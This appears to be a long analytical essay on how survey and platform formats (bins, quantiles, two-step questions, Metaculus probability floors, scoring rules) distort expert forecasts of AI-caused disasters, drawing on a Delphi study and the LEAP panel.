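The published figures are means, so a minority of very high answers may have raised them, as fifty-fifty answers can in public surveys. If 90 of the 120 self-declared experts on dangerous capabilities had answered 10% and 30 had answered 56%, the mean would be the reported 21.5%. Something like this may have happened, because Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophe. Means have an advantage here because the medians for five levels need not add up to 100%. But the data are public, and printing the medians next to the means would show how far a worried minority raised the figures.

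The same skew could explain why no average fell below 5%. Among the 48 experts who rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, one put the chance that this risk was "nothing" above 99.999%. If five of the 48 had answered 48% and the rest zero, the mean would still be 5%. The lowest averages may therefore reflect a few high answers more than an even split, and if so, w could be well below 0.25.

The experts also partly selected themselves. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that people may worry most about the risks they specialize in. They add that the participants, as specialists in AI risk, may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track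 record. In the extinction tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI was about eight times as high among experts as among superforecasters.

One question partly avoided the problem of specialists, because all 272 experts could pick their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralization came second. Both had also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked only twentieth for severity. The difference could be due to the wider group of respondents, the different question, or a kind of harm that the severity scale misses.

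In the second and third rounds, the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers and showed a chart of everyone's. This saved time, but it also anchored experts to their own earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) modelled this kind of bias in online and workbook surveys, together with the bias towards equal shares. It found that the order of the questions, and whether they appeared on the same page, could change the size of the bias, and that some anchoring persisted even with a careful design.

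Suppose an expert answered 20% in the first round, then read the others' arguments and now believes 10%. If the equal share and the old answer each have a weight of a quarter, the new answer will be 0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%, or 15%, so it will move only half as far as the expert's belief. Similar answers in the first and last rounds would therefore be weak evidence that the experts had settled views. Giving half the panel blank forms in the later rounds would show how much the old answers influenced the new ones.

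One expert in the study, who had lowered some answers by about five points for the scenario with new measures, wondered how much bias had influenced a shift of "a round number like 5-10%".

### One level for mass death and lost democracy

The top level on the scale covers any of the following: more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. If several kinds of harm were possible, the experts were supposed to use the highest level. An expert could therefore consider catastrophe likely without expecting many people to die.

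Financial losses may have been the easiest way for a harm to count as catastrophic. After a trial with six experts, the team raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some harms already exceeded the lower figure every year. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion, and one expert asked where such losses belonged. The same expert noted that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the scale would count it as a catastrophe even in a flourishing economy. Another expert used a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently the $100 billion spread over five years, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI had already passed it.

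So the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may combine forecasts of mass death with estimates of the cost of cybercrime. Readers cannot use the published averages to work out the chance that AI kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm grouped at each level may not be equally severe, and suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think a separate Delphi study would be needed to agree on a better scale.

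They argue that a single rating per risk would have hidden each expert's uncertainty, and that a sixth level would have made an already long survey harder for little gain in precision. They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, since a true chance of 1.3% would satisfy it for false information. They find it difficult to compare their results with forecasting tournaments, which used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The tournament estimates they cite ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of the thresholds was 800 million deaths.

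The 24 averages also don't add up to a forecast of how many catastrophes there will be. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the probability of zero catastrophes would be 0.9^18, or 15%. If every catastrophe came about through dangerous capabilities, that probability could be as high as 78.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that it is 15%, because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The risks also overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

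### Choosing bins for a count

A researcher who asks for a count of AI disasters has to choose bins, and the same arithmetic applies. Take the forecaster who expects 0.2 disasters by the end of 2030 under the Poisson distribution, and suppose that w is 0.25. With four bins, each has an equal share of 25%:

| Disasters by the end of 2030 | Belief | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 18.5% |
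| 2 to 5 | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 6 or more | Almost 0% | 6.3% |

The stated chance of at least one disaster rises from 18.1% to 32.3%. The last bin is distorted most, getting 6.3% even though the forecaster considers six disasters almost impossible. Even if every bin counts at its lowest value, the reported probabilities imply 0.71 expected disasters, more than three times the forecaster's actual expectation.

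Adding bins makes this worse, because the numbers above zero can be split into more bins but zero cannot. With two bins, "0" and "1 or more", the stated chance of at least one disaster would be 26.1%. With a separate bin for each number from 0 to 5 and one for 6 or more, it would be 35.0%.

The two-step question reduces the distortion. Its first step gives the same 26.1% chance of at least one disaster as the form with two bins. If the second step has bins for 1, 2 to 5, and 6 or more, the last bin gets 8.3% of that 26.1%, or only 2.2%. The 26.1% is still too high, since a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50%.

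When a count has a track record, the researcher can choose bins that are about equally likely. If the base rate suggests around eight events, the Poisson probabilities are 19% for 0 to 5 events, 26% for 6 or 7, 26% for 8 or 9, and 28% for 10 or more. Leaning towards an even split then barely distorts the forecasts of people who agree with the base rate, but it pulls those with good reasons to disagree back towards the researcher's own expectation.

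No base rate can guide the choice of bins for disasters that have never happened, but the researcher can measure the pull by randomly giving half the forecasters two bins and the other half four. Under the formula, the two groups' stated chances of at least one disaster should differ by w/4. A gap of about six points would therefore mean a w of roughly 0.25, and the researcher could correct both sets of answers for it. This assumes that w is the same for both forms. A third group with seven bins would test that assumption, because its answers should average about 35% if w is the same there too.

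## Quantiles, dates and the chance of at least one: the LEAP panel

In mid-2026, the median expert on a standing panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the extinction survey, collected this forecast by asking first for the chance that such an event happens, then for the year if it does. These answers are enough to estimate roughly how many such disasters the experts expected. In the same survey, the institute asked for a count, the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, and those answers are much harder to interpret.

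### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has received a new survey roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. The institute mostly invited experts from lists of highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies and think tanks, and it pays them $2,000 a year.

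People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that worries a lot about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues found that giving them less weight hardly changed the results. But the early surveys covered topics like electricity use and maths tests, and the weighting could matter more for questions about disasters.

LEAP asks for a probability when something either happens or doesn't, and usually for three quantiles when the answer is a quantity. For the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median answers were 9%, 18% and 28% for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Respondents also see past data, which can anchor them. On this question they saw a current level of 2%, but the researchers behind that figure later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%. A forecast of 18% was nine times the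 figure the experts saw, but only about four times the middle of the revised range.

The wording of a question has already led to one error in reporting the panel's forecasts. In the first survey, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. That is a different quantity, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would also answer 23%, while giving no chance to a majority for "rapid". According to comments under the announcement *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal published a full explanation of the error, and the institute revised its report.

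### Whether and when

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major harm event by 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

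Under a Poisson distribution, each of these figures implies a count forecast. The experts' probability of zero events is 38%, so their expected number of events is −ln(0.38), or 0.97.

| Group | None by 2050 | Exactly one | Two or more | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38% | 37% | 25% | 0.97 |
| Superforecasters | 30% | 36% | 34% | 1.20 |
| Public | 65% | 28% | 7% | 0.43 |

The experts and superforecasters also agreed on the dates. Both groups gave even odds that an event, if one happens, will happen by 2035. The institute also reports that both gave "a one-in-four chance of such an event happening by 2031", without repeating the condition. Read literally, this means an overall chance of 25%. If the condition still applies, the overall chance is a quarter of 62%, or 15.5%.

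The second reading is much more plausible. Half of 62% is 31%, so the literal reading would have the experts' overall chance rise from nothing to 25% in the five and a half years to the end of 2031, and then by only six points in the next four. The implied rate would fall from 5.2% a year to 2.1%, then go back up to 4.0% after 2035. With the condition, the rate is far steadier:

| By the end of | Chance if an event happens by 2050 | Overall chance | Yearly rate since the previous date |
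|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 15.5% | 3.1% |
| 2035 | 50% | 31% | 5.1% |
| 2050 | 100% | 62% | 4.0% |

To calculate the rates, convert each overall chance into an expected count and divide the increase by the number of years. For example, the expected count is 0.17 by the end of 2031 and −ln(0.69), or 0.37, by the end of 2035, so it grows by 0.20 in four years. The average from mid-2026 to 2050 is just under 4% a year. A forecaster who assumed that constant rate would put the one-in-four date in the autumn of 2030 and the even-odds date in late 2035, very close to the panel's answers. If the experts meant the start of each year instead of the end, the three rates would be 3.7%, 5.1% and 3.7%.

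A flat rate of disasters is a little surprising from people who expect AI to spread through the economy, given that the AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents for 2025 than for 2024. The experts may think that safeguards will improve as fast as use grows. Or perhaps no individual expert forecast a flat rate, and it appears only because it was calculated from separate medians.

Leaving out the condition can also mislead readers about the date of an event. In the previous survey, the institute asked for the chance that most LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median answers for the date, if that happens, were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Forecasting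 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes this in a heading as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%, which is half of 80%. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%.

### Multiplying two medians

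The 15.5% for 2031 is the median answer to one question multiplied by the median answer to another, which is not in general the median of anyone's overall forecasts. Three invented forecasters have the same medians as the panel:

| Forecaster | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2031 if one happens | Overall chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Moderate | 62% | 25% | 15.5% |
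| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | 57% |

Multiplying the medians works here because the people who think a disaster likely also expect it soon. If the moderate had said 10% in the second step, the pessimist 25% and the optimist 60%, the median for each step would be the same, but the overall chances would be 6.2%, 23.8% and 12%, with a median of 12%. The true median for the panel could be even lower, but it cannot be above 25%, because at least half the experts gave 25% or less in the second step, and multiplying by the first answer cannot raise that figure.

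The median date also counts every expert equally, including those who doubt the event will happen at all. In the table, the three forecasters' average chance of a disaster is 24.8% by 2031 and 59% by 2050. Together, these averages imply a 42% chance that a disaster comes by 2031 if one happens by 2050, far above the median of 25%. An analyst who wants the group's view of the date should give more weight to experts who think the event is likely.

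The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking a median. Similarly, for another question in the survey, it divided each respondent's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by their probability of one from any cause, then took the median of those ratios. With rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI. Dividing the two median probabilities, 10% and 15%, happens to give the same answer.

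Even when each person's answers are multiplied correctly, the two steps cover only the first event. A forecaster might give a 48% chance that AI will turn out fairly safe, with 0.3 disasters expected by 2050, and a 52% chance that it will not, with 3 expected. This forecaster would also say 62%, but expects 1.7 disasters instead of 0.97 and gives a 43% chance of two or more instead of 25%. An insurer would set quite different premiums based on these two forecasts. A third step, in which forecasters give the chance of a second event by 2050 if there is at least one, would distinguish them.

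Still, the two steps solve a problem with asking only for dates. In the same survey, the institute reported dates for when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. This format works when nearly everyone expects the event to happen eventually. But an expert who gives a harm event a 62% chance by 2050 cannot name a year before 2050 for the 75% mark, and one who gives it 20% cannot name one even for the 25% mark. The first step lets both experts give a probability that the event won't happen by 2050.

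### Counting authoritarian states

The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates democracies every year, classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

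The count of authoritarian states starts at two, so the number of additional ones starts at zero, and quantile questions are poor at measuring small chances that this number will change. LEAP's usual three quantiles would all be two both for an expert who considers any change impossible and for one who sees a 24% chance of a third authoritarian state. Adding the 5% and 95% quantiles helps only a little. The table shows which chances of at least one event are compatible with some sets of answers, if the number of events follows a Poisson distribution.

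| Answers at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Up to 0.05 | Up to 5% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 to 0.29 | 5% to 25% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.29 to 0.36 | 25% to 30% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 30% to 50% |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.96 to 1.37 | 62% to 75% |

The second row follows from two conditions. The answer at the 75% mark is zero, so the probability of zero, e^(−λ), must be at least 75%, which means λ is at most −ln(0.75), or 0.29. The answer at the 95% mark is one, so the probability of zero must be below 95%, which means λ is above −ln(0.95), or 0.05. Every forecaster whose λ is between those limits gives the same five numbers, although one near the upper limit expects more than five times as many events as one near the lower limit. The experts' forecast for harm events, at 0.97, falls just inside the last row, where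 the answers begin to differ from one another.

Better incentives would not help. LEAP's scoring formula for quantile answers penalizes a guess at the 75% mark three times as much for being one too low as for being one too high. A forecaster who gives an event a 6% chance and one who gives it a 24% chance therefore both do best by answering zero at all three marks. They then get identical scores whatever happens, so the scoring does not reward the more accurate one.

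Murphy and colleagues turn quantiles into full distributions by fitting smooth curves to them, and they warn that the results may be less reliable beyond the 25% and 75% marks. If an expert answers two for all three quantiles, the best-fitting curve is a spike at two. Any probability the expert gave to a third authoritarian state would then be lost from the pooled forecast.

The rapid-progress figures have a related problem. They appear to be answers at the 75% and 95% marks converted into chances, and the conversion is imprecise for whole numbers. An answer of four at the 75% mark means that the chance of three or fewer is below 75%, so the chance of four or more is above 25%, but it could be 26% or 45%. Combined with that answer, an answer of five at the 95% mark means that the chance of five or more could be anywhere from just over 5% to 25%.

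The published figures barely constrain the chance that at least one more large economy becomes authoritarian. If democracies collapse independently of each other, a 25% chance of two more implies a roughly 62% chance of at least one more. If they always collapse in pairs, because the same surveillance technology undermines several at once, the chance of at least one more could also be 25%. A single fixed-value question, "What is the chance that the count will be three or higher?", would settle this.

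The institute describes the result as the chance of two of the eight democracies now among the largest economies "backsliding into authoritarianism". But the number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies in 2040 could also rise if the economy of one overtook Canada's. And a democracy could deteriorate badly without changing the count, by becoming what the Economist Intelligence Unit calls a "hybrid" regime, a category between democracies and authoritarian states.

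### What experiments say about the two forms

Researchers have compared quantile and fixed-value questions since the 1970s, mostly for quantities such as prices and populations. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions on Continuous Variables* (1978), David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards asked some participants for quantiles, including those at 1% and 99%, and others for probabilities for values the researchers had chosen. A well-calibrated person's range from 1% to 99% should miss the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it 34% of the time when participants gave quantiles and 5% of the time when they gave probabilities.

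Thirty years later, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Their quantile version kept the probability shown on a wheel fixed and varied the value of the unknown quantity, while the other version kept the value fixed and varied the probability. Fixing the value gave slightly but consistently more accurate and precise answers, with fewer in an impossible order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

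More recently, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which Budescu also co-wrote, supported using quantiles. In the study, 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. They either gave values for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles or divided 100% among five bins, such as "less than 80" roubles and "at least 80 and less than 85". Each participant answered several sets of six questions over a series of surveys, so the researchers could check whether the same people did well each time.

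| Measure of consistency | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among a person's scores on the six questions in a set (0 to 1) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys that accuracy in the three surveys between them explained | 66% | 17% |

Zhu and colleagues used simulated data to study why scores from bins are so noisy. Good and bad forecasters get similar scores when the outcome lands where most people expected. When it lands far away, the only people with perfect scores are poor forecasters who bet heavily on an extreme bin and got lucky. Quantile scores separate people better, but some participants misunderstood the format and gave their five numbers in descending order, or made them rise and fall as if drawing a bell curve. LEAP's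 software is designed to reject answers in the wrong order, and Murphy and colleagues drop any that get through.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues wanted to find talented forecasters, so they needed a format that ranks people consistently, which is possible even if everyone's ranges are too narrow. Seaver and colleagues looked at whether the ranges were wide enough, which matters more to someone planning for disasters. Zhu and colleagues also compared quantiles with a full set of bins, which pulls people towards giving each bin an equal share, whereas a question about the chance of at least one event names only one value.

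The case for fixed values is stronger for rare counts than these experiments suggest. A range that is too narrow puts too much probability on zero. If a forecaster's honest answers are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, a slightly narrower range makes them all 0, and the implied chance of at least one event drops from as much as 25% to below 5%. Quantiles probably also lose their advantage in identifying skilled forecasters, since everyone who answers zero throughout gets the same score. The main objection to fixed values is that the researcher's choice of them may anchor people, as the examples did in the extinction survey. For a count near zero, though, "at least one" is an obvious choice that reveals little about what the researcher expects.

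The choice also affects forecasts of dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some for the chance of a milestone within a given number of years, and others for the number of years until its chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. As in earlier surveys of this kind, researchers given fixed years forecast later dates than those given fixed probabilities. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will, while someone asked about the next 10 years can simply give a low probability.

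The description of the milestone made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two descriptions, since earlier summary charts showed only the answers about tasks. It also recommends showing the middle half of individual forecasts, so that readers can see how much the researchers disagree.

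LEAP's harm question uses both forms. The first step fixes a year, 2050, and the second appears to fix probabilities and ask for years. If the pattern from the researcher surveys also holds for this panel, its dates are somewhat earlier than a fixed-year question would have produced, and 15.5% for 2031 is a little too high. The institute could check this by asking a random half of the panel directly for the chance of a harm event by the end of 2031.

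### Fifteen percent here, twenty-one there

In the Delphi study, the mean chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5% by 2030. LEAP's figure is only about 15% by 2031, though it covers harm of every kind and its threshold is 50 deaths, which the Delphi scale would class as merely "substantial". Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a catastrophe with a million deaths is more likely than an incident with 50.

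| | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Least harm that counts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Over a million deaths, $100 billion, or a global loss of democracy or privacy |
| What the experts judged | A single event | Harm from one kind of risk over five years |
| Who answered | A broad panel, mostly by invitation | 120 people who said they knew this risk, some of them volunteers |
| Format | Chance by 2050, then the year | 100 points shared among five levels |
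| Summary | Product of two medians | Mean |

The choice between median and mean could by itself account for much of the gap. The three invented forecasters above have a median of 15.5% for 2031 and a mean of 24.8%. If LEAP's experts disagree as much as those three, using the mean would put LEAP above the Delphi figure instead of below it. Murphy and colleagues found in their first three surveys that disagreement among experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, so a large difference between mean and median would not be surprising.

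The difference between an event and a total matters most for financial losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects yearly losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation between those years gives a total of about $171 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, its share would pass the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, from one kind of crime in one country. None of it would count for LEAP unless a single event caused $100 billion of damage.

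The Delphi scale also includes harms that LEAP's question leaves out, such as MIT's example of a collapse of democratic norms. The pull towards equal shares can hardly have changed the Delphi figure, but it may have lowered LEAP's slightly. On the yes-or-no first step, an expert who believed the chance was 65% might have said 62%.

The LEAP panel also forecast a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. A disaster with a million deaths lies between that catastrophe and the 50-death event. If the chance falls by a constant factor each time the number of deaths grows tenfold, a million-death disaster would have a chance of about 0.7% with slow progress and 3% with rapid progress. These estimates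 are crude and probably too high, because part of the 15% comes from the $100 billion alternative and involves no deaths. They are still well below the Delphi study's 21.5%, which suggests that many of the Delphi experts who put points on "catastrophic" were thinking of something other than a million deaths.

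## Sliders, bins and answer limits on forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast world events, the lowest probability anyone can give a yes-or-no event is 0.1%. The graduates who put human extinction at 1 in 15 million would have had to answer 1 in 1,000, which is 15,000 times as high. On questions with a numerical answer, forecasts must instead include a minimum of about 1% probability spread over all the possible answers. For a rare count, the part of that 1% that falls on the worst outcomes can be much larger than the probability the forecaster would have given them. Few readers of these forecasts are likely to know about either rule.

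### From sliders to a stored curve

The writer of a numerical question chooses a lowest and a highest value. Each end of this range can be closed, which rules out answers beyond it, or open, which allows them. Metaculus gives the example of a candidate's share of the vote, where a range from 0% to 100% should have closed ends, but a range from 30% to 70% should have open ones because the result could fall outside it. For a count of AI disasters, the natural choice is a range closed at zero and open at the top.

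The forecaster then sees a graph of the range with sliders underneath. One slider moves the peak of a bell-shaped curve, and the others change its width and lean. A table shows the median, the 25% and 75% quantiles, and the probability beyond each open end. Someone who expects the answer to fall in one of two places can combine up to five curves and set a weight for each. A switch turns the graph into a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the answer will be below each value. For a while after a question opens, the site hides the other users' combined forecast so that the first few answers don't anchor the rest.

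Metaculus stores a forecast as a list of points on the cumulative curve. Most numerical questions have 201 points, which cut the range into 200 steps. The site's published rules for programs that submit these lists directly require at least 0.005% of the probability in every step, so the 200 steps together contain at least 1%. No step may contain more than 20%, and at least 0.1% must lie beyond each open end of the range.

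The bell was originally a normal distribution. In *Numerical question updates*, Metaculus announced a switch to the logistic distribution, which has thicker tails, and introduced open ends at the same time. The two curves are similar near the peak but differ a lot in the tails. If each is centred on 10 with half its probability between 9 and 11, the normal curve gives a 0.04% chance of an answer above 15, and the logistic curve gives 0.41%.

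### A bell curve with its peak at zero

These rules suit prices better than counts. On an ordinary numerical question with a range of 0 to 20 AI disasters, each step is 0.1 wide and can hold at most 20% of the probability. A forecaster who gives zero an 81.9% chance therefore has to spread that probability over at least five steps, from 0 to 0.5.

Metaculus now has discrete questions for such cases, with one step for each possible count. The cap on a step rises as the number of steps falls, and with 21 possible answers it no longer limits anyone. Forecasters on the website still draw the forecast with sliders, though, and a single bell curve is a poor match for a rare count. Suppose the forecaster who expects 0.2 disasters puts the peak at zero and sets the width so that zero gets 81.9%. If each count takes the area from half a unit below it to half a unit above, the result is the third column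 of this table:

| Disasters | Belief | Single bell curve | Bell curve after the site's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 to 20 | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0.88% |

The bell curve makes two disasters less than half as likely as the forecaster believes, and three or more about a fifth as likely. A second curve with a small weight could fix this, but few people would bother to add one for an outcome with a chance below 2%.

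The last column shows the site's floor, a minimum probability for every answer. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a small, uniform amount of probability to every curve, and no outcome of a discrete question can fall below 1% divided by the number of outcomes. With 21 outcomes, each gets at least 0.048%. The 18 counts from 3 to 20 therefore get at least 0.86% in total, compared with 0.11% under the forecaster's Poisson distribution.

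If a program submits the Poisson probabilities directly, with no bell curve, the total probability of three or more depends on how the site applies the floor. If the site replaces 1% of the whole forecast with an even spread, the total is 0.97%. If it raises only the counts below the floor, the total is 0.92%. Both are about eight times what the forecaster believes.

The floor distorts the expected number of disasters more than the probability of zero, because it puts as much weight on 20 disasters as on one. Under the first reading, it raises the expected number from the forecaster's 0.2 to 0.30. A cautious question writer might have chosen a range from 0 to 100, which would raise the expected number to 0.70, more than three times the forecaster's figure.

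A question writer can avoid most of this by ending the range at 2 and leaving the top open. The rules then require only 0.1% for three or more disasters, slightly less than the forecaster's own 0.11%. But three disasters and thirty would count as the same outcome.

Software can also introduce errors when it converts curves into whole numbers. In a bug report on Metaculus' toolkit for forecasting bots, a developer describes a question about how many nations had joined a treaty. The obvious answer was 12, but the code put the weight on 11. On a scale of 0 to 20, a confident bot would have given the right answer little more than the minimum probability. The developer also reports that the software rejected a forecast with 0% several times in a row, because it required each number to be higher than the last. Forecasts of rare events can easily contain such runs of zeros.

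### Options, whole percents and thresholds

For a short list of outcomes, a question writer can use multiple choice instead. Metaculus requires the probabilities to add up to 100%, and an "Auto-sum" button shares out whatever is missing in proportion to the existing answers. For example, it turns 80%, 16%, 2% and 0.5% into 81.2%, 16.2%, 2.0% and 0.5%. Because the button keeps the ratios, it doesn't pull the answers towards equal shares, although the list of options may already have pulled them that way through partition dependence.

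Metaculus also has question groups, in which forecasters answer several related questions on one page. The site scores each question separately and doesn't require the forecasts to add up to 100%. This suits overlapping questions, such as whether something will happen by 2027, by 2028 or by 2029.

Other platforms have coarser scales. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows forecasts and the group's consensus in whole percents. In December 2025 the consensus was 1% for a Chinese invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island within six months. It was also 1% for a substantive federal AI law in the United States in the 20 days left before the question's deadline.

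A displayed 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. If that were the chance of an attack in each six-month period, the chance over five years would be 4.9% at the lower figure and 14.0% at the upper one. A defence planner would care about that difference. A forecaster who moved from 1.4% to 0.6% would also appear not to have moved.

The RAND site also has questions with bins. One was about how long a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would last if one began in 2025. The consensus gave 6% each to "30 days" and "31-60 days", although the second bin covers thirty times as many possible lengths. Forecasters may have expected a truce with a fixed term of 30 days, so the equal probabilities are only weak evidence that the bins influenced them.

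FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions* describes software that researches and answers questions with nested thresholds. A user lists several cut-offs for one quantity, from easiest to hardest, such as an oil price above $80, $90, $100 and $120. The software considers them together and returns a probability for each. FutureSearch says that forecasting each option separately produces probabilities that don't add up.

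According to FutureSearch, the most common error is to treat overlapping outcomes as separate categories. For example, a forecaster might put the chances of at least one, two and three disasters at 18.1%, 1.8% and 0.1%. If software scaled these up in proportion so that they added up to 100%, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 18.1% to 91%.

Thresholds suit small counts because a researcher can add one, such as "at least ten", without making the forecaster lower any other probability.

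### Why scores barely punish errors near zero

Scores on forecasting platforms do little to reward people for getting small probabilities right, so they don't make up for coarse answers. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and anyone who gave 0% to an event that happened would score minus infinity, which is one reason for a floor on answers. The Brier score, another common rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

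Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. But the penalty for a wrong answer can be tiny. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected loss is:

- Log score: q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))
- Brier score: (p − q)²

When the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%, the expected loss from the error is −0.0023 + 0.0090, or 0.0067, under the log formula and 0.00008 under the Brier formula. Someone who says 60% about a fair coin toss loses 0.020 and 0.01, respectively. The log score therefore penalizes a tenfold error about a rare event about a third as much as a small error about a coin, and the Brier score penalizes it less than a hundredth as much.

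Metaculus converts log scores into points. On a yes-or-no question, an answer of 50% scores 0 and the maximum is +99.9. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 1.3 points less than one who said 0.1%. If it does happen, the forecaster who said 1% loses 564 points and the one who said 0.1% loses 897. When the true chance is 0.1%, saying 1% lowers the score by about one point on average.

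Such small differences show up only over many questions. Suppose two people forecast 100 unrelated events that each have a 1% chance of happening. One says 1% every time, and the other says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the worse forecaster scores better. A forecasting site that ran a few dozen questions on AI disasters could easily give its prizes to forecasters whose probabilities were too low.

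The scores also provide little information about how a forecaster divides the probability above zero. On a multiple-choice question, the score depends only on the probability given to the option that occurs, which the site compares with an equal share for every option. With four options, a forecaster who gives zero disasters 81.9% would score about +86 if none happened, however they divided the other 18.1% among one, two and more.

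The 0.1% limit on yes-or-no answers therefore has little effect on forecasters' scores, but it may mislead readers. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in a million loses about 0.14 points on average by entering 0.1%, although the site then shows a risk a thousand times higher than the forecaster believes. The combined forecast on Metaculus is a median that gives recent answers more weight, so if most people enter 0.1%, the median will also be 0.1%. Readers then cannot tell whether those forecasters believe the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

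### Experiments with drawing tools and bins

Researchers have tested several ways of entering a whole distribution, mostly with quantities such as temperatures. None of the experiments below used a count that was probably zero. The closest test of a Metaculus-style tool is *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and De Haan, 2023). They showed 24 bar charts to 372 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them for copying each chart accurately within 45 or 15 seconds.

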